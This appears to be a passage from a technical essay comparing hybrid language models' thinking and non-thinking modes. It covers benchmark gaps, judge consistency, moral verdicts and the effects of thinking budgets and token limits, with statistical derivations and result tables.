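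The closest case to such a conflict is the stray closing marker in the replies of Adhinarta and colleagues' distilled students. The prompt indicates that thinking is over, but the trained weights make more thinking probable, so the two favor different next tokens. Even there, the model reasons for a while, closes the block and writes up its solution in the usual order. It behaves like a model in thinking mode given the wrong prompt, with no sign of a second answer competing with the first.

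## How answers differ between the modes on the same questions

The two modes don't seem to compete within a single reply, but they could still answer the same question differently. Researchers can check this on any finished hybrid, including closed models such as Claude, by asking each question in both modes. However, a language model can also give different answers when asked the same question twice in the same mode, so some differences between the modes are due to chance.

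### How much disagreement is chance

Two replies to the same question can differ by chance even if every setting stays the same. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the first with probability p in non-thinking mode and q in thinking mode. Two non-thinking replies disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two thinking replies with probability 2q(1 − q). One reply from each mode disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average disagreement within the modes from the disagreement between them leaves the part that comes from the mode:

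$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \frac{2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)}{2} = (p-q)^2$$

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the non-thinking mode gives one of them with probability 0.7 while the thinking mode gives it with probability 0.9. One reply from each mode will disagree 34 percent of the time. Two non-thinking replies will disagree 42 percent of the time and two thinking replies 18 percent, an average of 30 percent. The difference between modes therefore adds only 4 percentage points of disagreement, which is the square of the 0.2 difference in probability. With more than two possible answers, the added disagreement is half the sum of the squared differences in each answer's probability.

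The two modes can have the same average accuracy even when their accuracy differs on every question. For example, if non-thinking mode is right 90 percent of the time on half of a test's questions and 50 percent of the time on the rest, and thinking mode has the opposite pattern, both score 70 percent. The excess disagreement is still 0.4 squared, or 16 percentage points, on every question. When the average scores differ, the excess disagreement averaged over questions is at least the square of the gap between the scores.

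A single policy also answers differently with and without reasoning text, so even a large excess doesn't show that there are two policies. Which questions the modes disagree on, and in which direction, is more informative.

Testers tend to change other settings along with the mode. Qwen tested Qwen3's thinking mode at a temperature of 0.6 and its non-thinking mode at 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. In non-thinking mode, Qwen also penalized tokens that had already appeared in the reply. It did this in thinking mode only for two writing tests. These choices could account for some of the difference between the modes' scores.

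### Hard problems and ordinary requests

Qwen published final scores for Qwen3-235B-A22B in both modes on 23 tests, 11 of which are in the table. ZebraLogic consists of logic-grid puzzles, MMLU-Redux covers general knowledge, and BFCL measures whether a model calls software tools correctly. In Arena-Hard, another model rates replies to open-ended requests.

| Test | Thinking | Non-thinking | Difference |
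|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'25 | 81.5 | 24.7 | +56.8 |
| AIME'24 | 85.7 | 40.1 | +45.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 80.3 | 37.7 | +42.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 70.7 | 35.3 | +35.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 71.1 | 62.9 | +8.2 |
| MATH500 | 98.0 | 91.2 | +6.8 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 84.6 | 80.4 | +4.2 |
| MMLU-Redux | 92.7 | 89.2 | +3.5 |
| BFCL v3 | 70.8 | 68.0 | +2.8 |
| IFEval | 83.4 | 83.2 | +0.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 95.6 | 96.1 | −0.5 |

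Thinking mode scored higher on every test except Arena-Hard. That exception is probably noise, since Qwen3-32B scored higher on Arena-Hard with thinking (93.8) than without it (92.8). Chance can't explain the results on contest mathematics, where Qwen averaged scores over 64 replies to each problem. By the rule above, switching modes adds at least 21 points of disagreement over whether an AIME'24 answer is right.

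The gap between the modes is much larger on harder problems, at 7 points on MATH500 and 46 to 57 on AIME. This is partly because non-thinking mode already scores 91 percent on MATH500, which leaves little room to improve. Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect if thinking mode used the same mathematical ability with more room for trial and error. The gap also appears outside English. On AIME'24 problems in 55 languages, thinking mode scored 80.8 and non-thinking mode 32.4.

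The variation in the gap across subjects is harder to interpret because thinking helps most in the subjects that dominated Qwen3's thinking examples. Reasoning may be more useful in those subjects, or the model may have had more training on them in thinking mode. Comparing MATH500 with the AIME mostly avoids this problem because both test math.

The 35-point gap between the modes on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, is partly due to different prompts. In non-thinking mode, the Qwen team used the benchmark's standard prompt, which tells the model to return only the program. In thinking mode, the team removed that restriction so that the model could think more freely. The non-thinking model therefore had to write code without first writing out any reasoning, whereas on most other tests it could still reason in its visible answer.

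The near-equal scores on IFEval and Arena-Hard could mean that the two modes fail on the same instructions or on different ones. Qwen doesn't report results by question, so its scores don't show which.

### When thinking lowers accuracy

In newer models, thinking can also make answers worse. In October 2026, researchers published a test of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and other models on thirteen tasks about 3D objects. Most tasks consisted of a question about an object made of 10 to 15 small blocks, shown from two opposite sides. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B, averaged over five runs.

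| Task | Non-thinking (%) | Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count the different colours | 20.2 | 43.8 |
| Say whether the object fits in a container | 52.0 | 62.4 |
| Count the blocks | 34.0 | 28.6 |
| Match the object to flat projections | 42.5 | 37.1 |
| Say whether any column exceeds a given height | 86.2 | 78.8 |
| Count the visible floors | 74.0 | 65.8 |
| Average of all thirteen tasks | 39.7 | 40.2 |

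Thinking raised accuracy by 24 points on one task but lowered it on eight of the thirteen, by 5 to 8 points on several of them. These differences largely cancel out, as in the more extreme invented test above, so the two modes' averages differ by half a point.

The gains came on tasks that a model can break into steps and write down. To count colours, it can list each one as it finds it and check new ones against the list. Writing more doesn't help in the same way with matching two views of a solid object. The researchers read 65 reasoning texts from the best downloadable model on each task and from four proprietary models. Of the 44 that ended in a wrong answer, 42 contained a misreading of the image. The models often built on the misreading without correcting it.

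These losses don't show that a model has two policies, because thinking longer can also hurt a model that answers the same way in both modes. A single policy bases its answer on whatever text it has, including any mistaken description of an object. If most of the reasoning texts the model might write misdescribe the object, its accuracy with thinking can easily fall below its accuracy without it.

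The comparison also changed the prompts along with the mode. The thinking prompts told the models how to break each task into steps, while the non-thinking prompts were short. Reasoning was capped at 1,024 tokens, and many texts reached the cap before the model had decided on an answer. But the cap alone doesn't explain the losses. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy at counting blocks fell from 39.8 to 24.2 percent with thinking, and quadrupling the cap raised it only to 26.2 percent.

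One result suggests a weakness common to both modes. The researchers asked each model how many blocks of each colour an object had, and separately which colours were most common. The second answer should follow from the first. Averaged over twelve downloadable models, it matched the model's own counts on only 21.6 percent of objects without thinking and 21.9 percent with it. Thinking made the models much more consistent when they were asked how many different colours an object had, a question that suits a written list. Those answers matched the counts on 32.1 percent of objects without thinking and 55.1 percent with it.

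### When each mode judges the same replies

Scores also don't show whether thinking fixes mistakes or replaces them with new ones. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) includes figures that help answer this. The researchers had small Qwen3 models read a request with two replies and choose the better one. The pairs came from RewardBench, a benchmark that records which reply is better, and the models saw each pair in both orders. The table shows how often each mode chose correctly. The researchers don't name the model behind these figures, but the totals mostly match their results for Qwen3-4B.

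| Kind of request | Both right (%) | Both wrong (%) | Only thinking right (%) | Only non-thinking right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.43 | 2.10 | 2.66 | 1.82 |
| Difficult chat | 56.26 | 17.25 | 22.53 | 3.96 |
| Safety | 81.54 | 9.60 | 6.15 | 2.70 |
| Reasoning | 79.85 | 1.86 | 16.58 | 1.72 |

If the modes differed only by chance, each would be right where the other was wrong about equally often. On ordinary chat, the two rates were fairly close, at 2.66 and 1.82 percent. On reasoning, thinking was right where non-thinking was wrong almost ten times as often as the reverse. Thinking fixed many mistakes and introduced few, as one would expect from the same judge working more carefully.

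The figures in the reasoning row may be slightly wrong. They add up to an accuracy of 81.57 percent for non-thinking mode, but the main results list 77.06 percent. A gap of that size would not change the direction of the result.

The modes also shared many mistakes. On difficult chat, non-thinking mode was wrong on 40 percent of cases overall, but on 81 percent of those that thinking mode got wrong. On safety, the figures were 16 and 78 percent. Shared dispositions would produce this overlap, but any two judges tend to fail on the same hard cases. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to compare the overlap with that between two unrelated models of similar accuracy.

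Swapping the order of the two replies being judged gives a rough measure of how consistent each mode's verdicts are. Jayarao and colleagues found that on reasoning pairs the swap changed 24 percent of Qwen3-4B's non-thinking verdicts and 4 percent of its thinking ones. The two modes' verdicts differed on 18 percent of reasoning cases, so non-thinking verdicts changed more often when the order was swapped than they differed from thinking verdicts. Swapping the order isn't the same as drawing a second reply from the model, so the formula doesn't strictly apply, but much of the difference between the modes here seems to arise because thinking makes the verdict less dependent on irrelevant details.

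The researchers also tried to bias the judge directly, for instance by claiming that 90 percent of people preferred one reply or by making the worse reply longer. Over six such tests, including the swapped order, the judge kept its verdict 85 percent of the time on average without thinking and 91 percent with it. Lengthening the worse reply changed the most verdicts in both modes, leaving 74 percent unchanged without thinking and 83 percent with it. Thinking weakened the biases but did not remove them or replace them with others.

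Thinking improved safety judgments much less. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 84.2 to 87.7 percent and made almost no difference for the two smaller models. A written list of criteria raised the 4B model's non-thinking accuracy to 95.3 percent. These cases mostly depend on what counts as a good refusal, and a model that isn't given the standard won't necessarily infer it by thinking longer.

### Moral verdicts

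Questions with no agreed answer should reveal any difference in disposition between the modes, because thinking can't simply find the right answer. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. The scenarios included trolley problems, taboos that harm nobody, and current disputes such as predictive policing. Each model answered three times in each mode, and the majority answer counted as its verdict.

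The prompt asked for a yes-or-no verdict first, then a few sentences of reasoning. In non-thinking mode, the models therefore had to decide with little or no written reasoning beforehand, which makes this comparison stricter than most.

| Model | Average thinking tokens | Verdicts that changed with thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1 |
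| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9 |

Some of these changes are due to chance. Even within a single mode, a model's three verdicts differed on up to 7 scenarios. Majority verdicts vary less than single replies, so that much variation would change about five of them at most. The single changed verdict from Claude and from Gemini therefore isn't evidence that thinking had an effect, but DeepSeek's 8 and Qwen's 9 probably include some effect of thinking.

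Even those changes could reflect small shifts in preference. Madur ran DeepSeek and Qwen at a temperature of 0, at which a model that gives "yes" a slightly higher probability than "no" should answer "yes" every time. If thinking lowers the probability of "yes" from just above 50% to just below, the verdict reverses completely.

The amount of thinking varied 80-fold because each company defines its lightest setting differently. Claude's 33 tokens are only a sentence or two, so we can't infer much from its steady verdicts about what longer thinking would do. Gemini's thinking can't be turned off completely, so its comparison was between minimal and low thinking. The two models that thought longest changed their verdicts most, but Gemini wrote six times as much as GPT-5.5 and changed less, so length doesn't fully explain the changes.

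Madur also measured how far the five models agreed with one another, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D<sub>o</sub> is how often two models disagree, and D<sub>e</sub> is how often they would disagree if someone shuffled all the verdicts at random. Alpha is 1 when the models agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. The published figures imply that two models disagreed on about 10 percent of the scenarios without thinking, against about 44 percent for shuffled verdicts. That gives an alpha of 0.78, which was essentially unchanged at 0.79 with thinking.

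This near-equality is weaker evidence about hybrid models than it seems, because it compares models with each other, not the two modes of one model. Alpha could stay the same even if thinking pushed all five models towards the same new verdicts. The table's figures for changed verdicts are more relevant, and they average 5 percent, about half the rate at which two different companies' models disagree. The two modes of one model are therefore closer than two separate models usually are, though Qwen3.5-397B's 9 percent is almost as high as the rate of disagreement between different companies' models.

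Without thinking, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23 when the models could think, and the average number of pairs of models that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Agreement rose on ten of these scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven.

The first of two reasons to doubt this improvement is that Madur chose these scenarios because the models had disagreed on them. Some of that disagreement was chance, and chance disagreement tends to shrink on a second attempt, with or without thinking. Conversely, agreement on the 79 unanimous scenarios could only fall, and it dropped from 1.00 to 0.95. A second round without thinking would have shown how much of each change to expect from repetition alone.

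The other is the number of comparisons. A standard test gave the improvement a p-value of 0.026, so a result at least this strong would occur 2.6 percent of the time if thinking had no effect. Researchers usually accept anything below 5 percent. But Madur's analysis involved about 20 comparisons, and 20 independent tests at that threshold have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.25 percent. The p-value is about ten times that, so Madur calls the result suggestive.

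Thinking mostly changed verdicts on the disputed scenarios and seldom changed those on the unanimous ones. Madur's rates add up to 25 changed verdicts out of 500. Of these, 21 were on disputed scenarios, or one in five of the verdicts there, and 4 were on unanimous scenarios, or about 1 percent. Some of the unanimous verdicts may be memorised, however. The trolley problem and its variants appear in many textbooks and articles, and both modes could be repeating the usual answer.

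Thinking also made some models more even-handed. Madur included ten scenarios in three versions each, differing only in details such as a person's race or occupation. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten without thinking and on one with it. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two to one, while Claude and Gemini stayed at one. These numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with the judging results, where thinking also reduced the influence of details that shouldn't matter.

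### A blind spot that thinking doesn't remove

More thinking doesn't always have this effect. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) describes a mistake that models make in both modes even though they know enough to avoid it. In the experiment, a model reads a workplace conversation in which four sources disagree about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gives its own estimate. One source is an analyst whose message sometimes contains statistics that can't be right.

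In one version, the analyst reports that 49 percent of 2,400 customers stayed, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48.97 to 49.03. A sample of that size gives an interval of about 47 to 51. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would need millions of customers.

Pradhan and Goley measure the analyst's influence as

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure, and c is the average of the other sources. The value is 0 if the model ignores the analyst and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. Suppose the others average 82 percent, the analyst says 49, and the model answers 52. The score is (52 − 82)/(49 − 82), or 0.91.

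When the researchers showed the models only the analyst's claim and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the impossible interval at least 95 percent of the time. In the conversation, however, they mostly accepted it. Across three subjects, when the analyst disagreed with all the others, impossible statistics, which should have added no influence, added about 74 percent as much as valid ones did.

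All six models had reasoning turned on in the main experiment, so they could check. Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 15 percent of its reasoning texts but still endorsed the analyst in 65 percent of those cases. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious and then estimated 52 to 55 percent, close to the analyst's 49. Pradhan and Goley report the same pattern with reasoning turned off. The mistake therefore occurs in both modes, though it may not be equally strong in both.

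Telling the models to think carefully and evaluate all the sources critically barely changed the influence of impossible statistics (by at most 0.08). Specific instructions to check the numbers often worked better, but usually lowered the influence of valid statistics too. The models could do the arithmetic and had room to do it, but they rarely did unless the task was to review the claim.

The problem seems to be present before any reasoning starts. Pradhan and Goley trained a simple classifier to separate valid from impossible statistics using Qwen3-32B's activations at the end of the prompt, then tested it on subjects outside its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, its average score was 0.87 when the claim stood alone but fell to 0.52 in the full conversation. If the model hasn't detected the impossible statistic when it begins to write, both modes start at the same disadvantage.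 But Pradhan and Goley caution that they haven't shown that this determines the answer once the model reasons at length.

### What two sets of dispositions would look like

Large gains on hard problems and biases shared by both modes are what one would expect if thinking mode gave the same dispositions more computation. Thinking helps when there are steps to work through or irrelevant details to set aside. It helps much less when the model lacks a standard, misreads the picture or doesn't check.

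The gains are stronger evidence than the shared biases. Two separate policies in one network would come from the same pretraining and much of the same later training, so they would probably inherit the same biases. Pradhan and Goley found the blind spot in models from Anthropic, Alibaba, OpenAI and the OLMo project. Since Claude and Qwen share it, it is not surprising that Qwen's two modes do too. A shared trait would favour one policy only if other models lacked it, as might be the case with an unusual opinion or a rare kind of mistake.

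Steady, conflicting preferences between the modes on questions that require little working out would instead point to two policies. For example, a model might approve of sacrificing one person to save five in 90 percent of its thinking replies and 10 percent of its direct ones, however the question was worded. The excess disagreement would then be 64 points. Or one mode might defer to authority while the other distrusted it. None of these experiments found conflicts like these, though only Madur's tested for changes in moral preference, and it used only 100 scenarios.

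Qwen3-32B has one difference between modes that we wouldn't expect from extra computation. Scores from its training stages show that it is considerably worse at writing to a requested length with thinking on. The model may have learned a separate habit in each mode, or the long text in the thinking block may make it harder to keep track of the instruction.

Even if the two modes gave strongly conflicting answers to moral questions, this second possibility would remain open, because the thinking block might contain a consideration that would have changed the direct answer too. To rule it out, researchers would need to give both modes identical reasoning. With Qwen3, they could put the same finished text in the thinking block after /think and after /no_think. However, Qwen3 was trained with an empty block after /no_think, so a full one might change the answer just because it is unfamiliar.

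## What thinking budgets show

Thinking budgets make it easy to compare the modes on identical reasoning text. If software closes the thinking block before the model has written anything in it, neither mode has any reasoning to work from, so any remaining difference must come from the mode itself. With larger budgets, researchers can also track how an answer changes as the reasoning grows and look for a gradual shift from one mode to the other.

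### Three ways to control thinking

Software outside the model enforces a cap on thinking. It counts the tokens in the thinking block and, at the limit, stops the model and closes the block, so the answer has to come next. Before closing the block, Qwen3's software adds its passage about the user's limited time, worded as if the model had decided to answer from its thinking so far. The model isn't given the limit in advance, so everything before the cut is what it would have written without a cap.

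Qwen3 can answer from unfinished thinking, although it was not trained to do so. The Qwen team believes this ability comes from thinking mode fusion, because a model that can answer after full reasoning and after none should also be able to answer after partial reasoning.

A developer can also state the budget in the prompt, so that the model can plan for it, for instance by choosing a quicker method or skipping a second check. But a language model has no built-in count of the tokens it has written, so it will keep to the budget reliably only if it has been trained to. One way to do this with reinforcement learning is to state a different budget with each question and lower the reward for replies that exceed it.

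An effort level replaces the numeric budget with a word such as "low" or "high". The word makes the model likely to stop earlier or later, but doesn't impose a cutoff. Developers can train effort levels by labeling short examples "low" and long ones "high", or by penalizing length more heavily at the lower levels.

Such penalties can change a model's writing a great deal. When JetBrains trained the direct-answer version of Mellum 2 with reinforcement learning, the model began to reason at length in its visible answers. JetBrains then reduced the reward for correct replies that contained words like "wait" and "hmm", and the reduction grew with the number of these words (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026, *Mellum 2 Technical Report*). Near the end of training, mathematics replies averaged 0.6 such words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. Mellum 2 has no effort levels, but a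 developer could create some by varying the penalty according to an effort level named in the prompt.

A cap is the cleanest of these controls for comparing modes, because it shortens the reasoning without changing the prompt. A stated budget or an effort level adds words to the prompt. Those words can affect both the reasoning and how the model answers from it, so a difference between low and high effort could come from either.

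### Smooth curves and sudden answers

Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy in mathematics rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens it could use, so each doubling added about the same number of points. If going from 4,000 tokens to 8,000 added five points, gaining five more would take roughly another 8,000. Anthropic plotted the curve for the 2024 AIME and noted that the model generally stopped before it reached its budget. Qwen published curves for Qwen3-235B on four tests of mathematics, programming and science, and described the improvement as smooth.

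Curves like these suggest a continuous range between the modes, which Junyang Lin described as the mark of a successful merge. But they average over many questions, and the average can rise smoothly even if no single question does. Suppose the model always gets question i wrong with fewer than T<sub>i</sub> thinking tokens and always gets it right with more. Its accuracy at a budget of T tokens is then

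$$\text{accuracy}(T) = \frac{\text{number of questions with } T_i \le T}{\text{number of questions}}$$

If three problems on a 30-problem test become solvable at 1,000 thinking tokens, three more at 2,000, three more at 4,000, and so on, accuracy rises by 10 points with each doubling. Overall accuracy then follows a logarithmic curve, even though each problem changes suddenly from unsolvable to solvable.

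To find out whether a model reaches its answer gradually or suddenly, researchers have to cut a single reasoning text at several points. Asking the same question many times at each budget wouldn't show this, because the model writes a different text each time. One text may reach the answer after 900 tokens and another after 3,000, so the chance of a correct answer could rise gradually with the budget even if each text reached the answer suddenly.

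*S1Arena-MM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thinking budgets on questions about images, video and audio. Thirteen models with a thinking mode each wrote one reasoning text per question, up to 2,048 tokens long. The researchers cut this text after 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, closed the thinking block each time and recorded the probability the model gave each possible answer, such as "A" or "yes". These were immediate answers, with no visible working after the thinking block.

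The published results are averages over questions, so they don't show when each answer changed. But the researchers also scored the probabilities, which gives a clue. They used the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_{o} \big(p(o) - t(o)\big)^2$$

Here p(o) is the model's probability for option o, and t(o) is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A model that put all its probability on one option for every question would score 0 when it was right and 2 when it was wrong, so its average score would be twice its error rate. The last column of the table gives that figure for comparison.

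| Model, on image questions | Thinking | Accuracy (%) | Brier score | Score if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 64.8 | 0.439 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Up to 2,048 tokens | 70.6 | 0.528 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Off | 64.5 | 0.461 | 0.710 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Up to 2,048 tokens | 68.5 | 0.545 | 0.630 |

Without thinking, both models spread their probability over several options. With thinking, their scores come much closer to those of a model that is always certain, so they have usually settled on one option by the end of a reasoning text. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark's answer to some questions is a spread of human opinions. The result fits the idea that individual answers flip, but a model could also become certain gradually.

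A sudden change in a model's answer doesn't mean that the model has switched modes. When a model works out 17 × 24, the probability that it answers 408 jumps once its reasoning text reaches 408. The same jump would occur in a model with a single policy that uses its earlier reasoning. The shape of the curve, whether smooth or abrupt, therefore can't distinguish between the three readings.

### Cutting the thinking block to nothing

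The zero-budget end of the curve is more useful because it tests whether the modes differ only in the amount of reasoning text. If they do, thinking mode with an empty block should behave like non-thinking mode. Lin and colleagues also tested this by giving the model its thinking prompt, closing the block at once and reading the answer. They compared the accuracy of these answers with the same model's accuracy with thinking off.

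The result depends on how each model's developer marks the mode in the prompt:

| Models | What the thinking prompt adds, apart from text in the block | Accuracy at budget zero, compared with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, five sizes | Nothing | Identical prompts, so no difference is possible |
| Qwen3.8-27B | A line that sets the reasoning effort | Lower |
| Gemma 4, two sizes | A thinking flag | Lower |
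| DiffusionGemma | A thinking flag | Lower |

Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma lost between 2.0 and 6.4 points on images and video. Lin and colleagues give only this range for the group, without separate figures for each model.

For Qwen3.5, the test compares a prompt with itself, so it can't be evidence for a single policy. It does show that the empty block is all that turns thinking off in these models. They could still have learned a special way of responding to that block. If so, their answers should change abruptly once it contains a few words, but this study didn't test for that, since its smallest budget above zero was 128 tokens. Qwen3 works the same way when a developer turns thinking off through the template. However, it also has typed flags, so researchers could run a real test by putting an empty block after /think and after /no_think and comparing the answers.

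For the other models, the strict one-policy reading fails. The reasoning text is the same in both cases, yet the answers differ, so the mode must affect the answer in some other way. Chance is an unlikely explanation, as the image tasks alone contain 23,000 questions. Asking for thinking and then preventing it lowered accuracy by about as much as thinking normally raises it. With up to 2,048 tokens of thinking, the same models scored between 2.9 and 5.8 points higher than with thinking off.

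This doesn't yet show that the models have two ways of answering. In training, a request to think presumably comes before a block containing some reasoning, so an empty block after the request is unfamiliar, and models often do worse on unfamiliar input. Even rewording a prompt can change accuracy by a few points. A useful control would be to add an irrelevant line, as long as the request to think, to the non-thinking prompt.

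Lin and colleagues' way of reading the answers may also exaggerate the loss, because they look only at the probabilities of the option labels and rescale them to add up to 1. A model asked to think may put most of its probability on words that begin a line of reasoning. Suppose it gives "A" 3 percent, "B" 2 percent and such words the other 95 percent. After rescaling, "A" has 60 percent and "B" has 40, although the model was very unlikely to give either reply. The model might recover most of the loss if it could write out some working in its visible answer, as hybrids usually can in non-thinking mode.

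At most, this shows that these models have learned to answer immediately after one kind of prompt and are less ready to do so after the other. The two-policy reading predicts such a difference, and the switch reading is compatible with it. If the one-policy reading is correct, the difference must be a side effect of the unusual prompt.

Accuracy can fall further when the thinking budget is just above zero. With a budget of 128 tokens, DiffusionGemma scored more than 13 points lower than with thinking off, on both images and video. At budget zero, the loss was at most 6.4 points, so the start of a reasoning text lowered accuracy more than no text did. DiffusionGemma may be a special case, because it refines many tokens together instead of writing them strictly in order, and the first 128 tokens of its text may make little sense alone. Still, its accuracy falls before it rises as the budget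 grows. This would not happen if the budget were a single dial that added useful work, but it could happen with a single policy whose answers sometimes depend on misleading reasoning text.

### Skipping thinking in models with only one mode

Ma and colleagues ran a test similar to the budget-zero test on pure reasoning models, which have no trained non-thinking mode. Their method, NoThinking, gives the model a one-sentence thinking block. Whatever the model does after that sentence is therefore its ordinary behaviour with almost no reasoning to draw on.

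When the thinking block is closed early, the model still writes a worked solution, probably because it normally explores at length inside the block and then writes a tidy solution after it, and closing the block cuts short only the exploration. Before Lai and Nissim trained their small reasoning model, skipping the block lowered its accuracy by about 12 points.

A reasoning model can therefore be given a usable non-thinking mode with almost no extra work. This supports the one-policy reading, at least for models before fusion. It also weakens Qwen's explanation that Qwen3 can answer from unfinished thinking because it was trained in two modes. If a model with one mode can answer after a single sentence in the thinking block, it may not need practice in two modes to answer after half a chain of thought. Qwen could check this by testing thinking budgets on the pre-fusion version of Qwen3.

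Testing the same version with its thinking block closed could show how much fusion adds to direct answers. Qwen3-32B scored 28.5 on AIME'24 in non-thinking mode just after fusion, but Qwen published no such score for the earlier version. A score close to 28 would mean that fusion mostly gave the model a flag for something it already did, while a much lower or higher score would mean that fusion taught it a different way to answer.

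### The cost of unfinished reasoning

Some limits cover the whole reply and not just the thinking block. In that case, long reasoning can use up all the tokens before the model gives an answer. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured the cost on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems. Their results for Qwen3-32B come from small samples, with different questions at each limit:

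| Limit on the whole reply | Questions | Non-thinking accuracy (%) | Thinking accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 120 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| 1,024 tokens | 60 | 98.3 | 88.3 |
| 2,048 tokens | 40 | 92.5 | 92.5 |

With a budget of 512 tokens, non-thinking mode solved every problem that thinking mode solved, plus 46 more. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, the two modes tied, but thinking mode used about four times as many tokens. Non-thinking accuracy fell from 98.3 to 92.5 percent, but the drop means little because the last sample has only 40 questions, of which the model missed three.

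Nie and colleagues explain the cost by separating finished replies from unfinished ones:

$$\text{accuracy} = F\,A_{\text{finished}} + (1-F)\,A_{\text{unfinished}}$$

F is the share of replies that end before the limit, and the two A terms are the accuracies on finished and unfinished replies. The researchers measured all three for Qwen3-8B at 512 tokens on all 1,319 questions. The model finished 37.4 percent of its replies and was right in 99.0 percent of those. It was right in 31.8 percent of the unfinished ones, where the researchers generally took the last number in the text as its answer. Its overall accuracy was 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8, or 56.9 percent.

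As an illustration, assume that Qwen3-32B had the same accuracy as the smaller model in each group. These are borrowed figures, not measurements of the 32B model. Its total of 60.0 percent would then mean that it finished about 42 percent of its replies:

$$0.42 \times 99.0 + 0.58 \times 31.8 \approx 60$$

Non-thinking mode scored 93.1 percent with Qwen3-8B at 512 tokens. By the same formula, thinking mode would have to finish about 91 percent of its replies to match that score, if its accuracies stayed the same. In practice, they would change as the token limit rose. Replies that finish within 512 tokens are mostly on easy questions, so the 99.0 percent accuracy on finished replies overstates how well the model would do if it could finish every reply.

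A single policy could explain all of this, since a model that starts with a long exploration would also fail if it reached the token limit before answering. Ma and colleagues found that skipping thinking had the same advantage at equal token limits in a model trained with only one mode.

Nie and colleagues also argue that thinking under a token limit hurts larger models more. At 512 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B scored only 18.4 percent with thinking, against 56.9 percent for Qwen3-8B. But Qwen3.5-9B scored even lower, at 15.5 percent, and Qwen3-32B did about as well as Qwen3-8B. The difference seems to come from the models' generation rather than their size. Qwen3.5 reasons at greater length, and the 27B model finished under 1 percent of its replies within the limit.

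### Finishing in the other mode

Nie and colleagues then tried to get answers from unfinished reasoning by handing it to non-thinking mode. The model reasons up to a limit, then runs again with thinking off, reads that reasoning and answers using a separate token allowance. This method is directly relevant to whether the modes can use each other's work.

The clearest test used 106 MATH500 problems that non-thinking mode had failed to finish in 512 tokens. Thinking mode then failed to finish any of them in 1,024 tokens. Taking whatever answer the unfinished text contained gave 10.4 percent accuracy. When non-thinking mode read the same text and answered, accuracy rose to 35.8 percent. It had only 256 tokens for this, half its earlier limit, so it probably built on the reasoning in the text instead of solving the problems from scratch.

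Across all 500 problems, the gain was smaller and depended on the cap on thinking tokens. The comparison method also tried a direct answer first and sent the harder problems to thinking mode, but it didn't use a second run to finish the answer. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, adding the second run raised accuracy from 55.0 to 67.2 percent, slightly below the 68.4 percent of non-thinking mode alone. With 4,096 tokens, it raised accuracy from 71.8 to 74.0 percent, above either mode alone.

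Non-thinking mode can therefore pick up a chain of thought that thinking mode left unfinished and use it to reach an answer. The one-policy and switch readings both predict this. The result is weaker evidence against the two-policy reading, because two separate models can often continue each other's work too. A better experiment would also force thinking mode to stop and answer from the same unfinished text. If the two modes then gave the same answers at the same rates, the choice of mode would have had no effect on the final step.

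### More thinking and different mistakes

A higher cap can also change the kinds of mistakes a model makes. Li, An and Du (2026), in *SANZARU*, had teams of three copies of a model defuse a simulated bomb. One could see the bomb but not hear, one held the manual but could not speak, and one could cut the wires but not see. A wrong action lost the game, and so did running out of rounds. The researchers ran Qwen-3.8-Flash through 216 games at each of three settings:

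| Thinking | Bomb defused | Wrong action | Out of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 44 (20.4%) | 97 | 75 |
| Up to 4,096 tokens | 66 (30.6%) | 109 | 41 |
| No cap | 129 (59.7%) | 27 | 60 |

Success rose with each increase in the thinking budget, but wrong actions first increased and then fell sharply. With thinking off, 71 teams never tried to act. The 4,096-token setting reduced that to 36, but many of the teams that now acted chose wrongly. Among games that did not run out of rounds, the success rate rose from 31 percent to 38 percent and then to 83 percent. The 4,096-token setting mostly made teams more likely to act, and their actions became much more reliable only when thinking was uncapped.

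The same delay appears on the harder puzzles, where success was 8.3 percent with thinking off, 12.5 percent with capped thinking and 50.0 percent with uncapped thinking. The earlier threshold model would produce this pattern if most hard puzzles needed more than 4,096 tokens of thinking at some point in the game.

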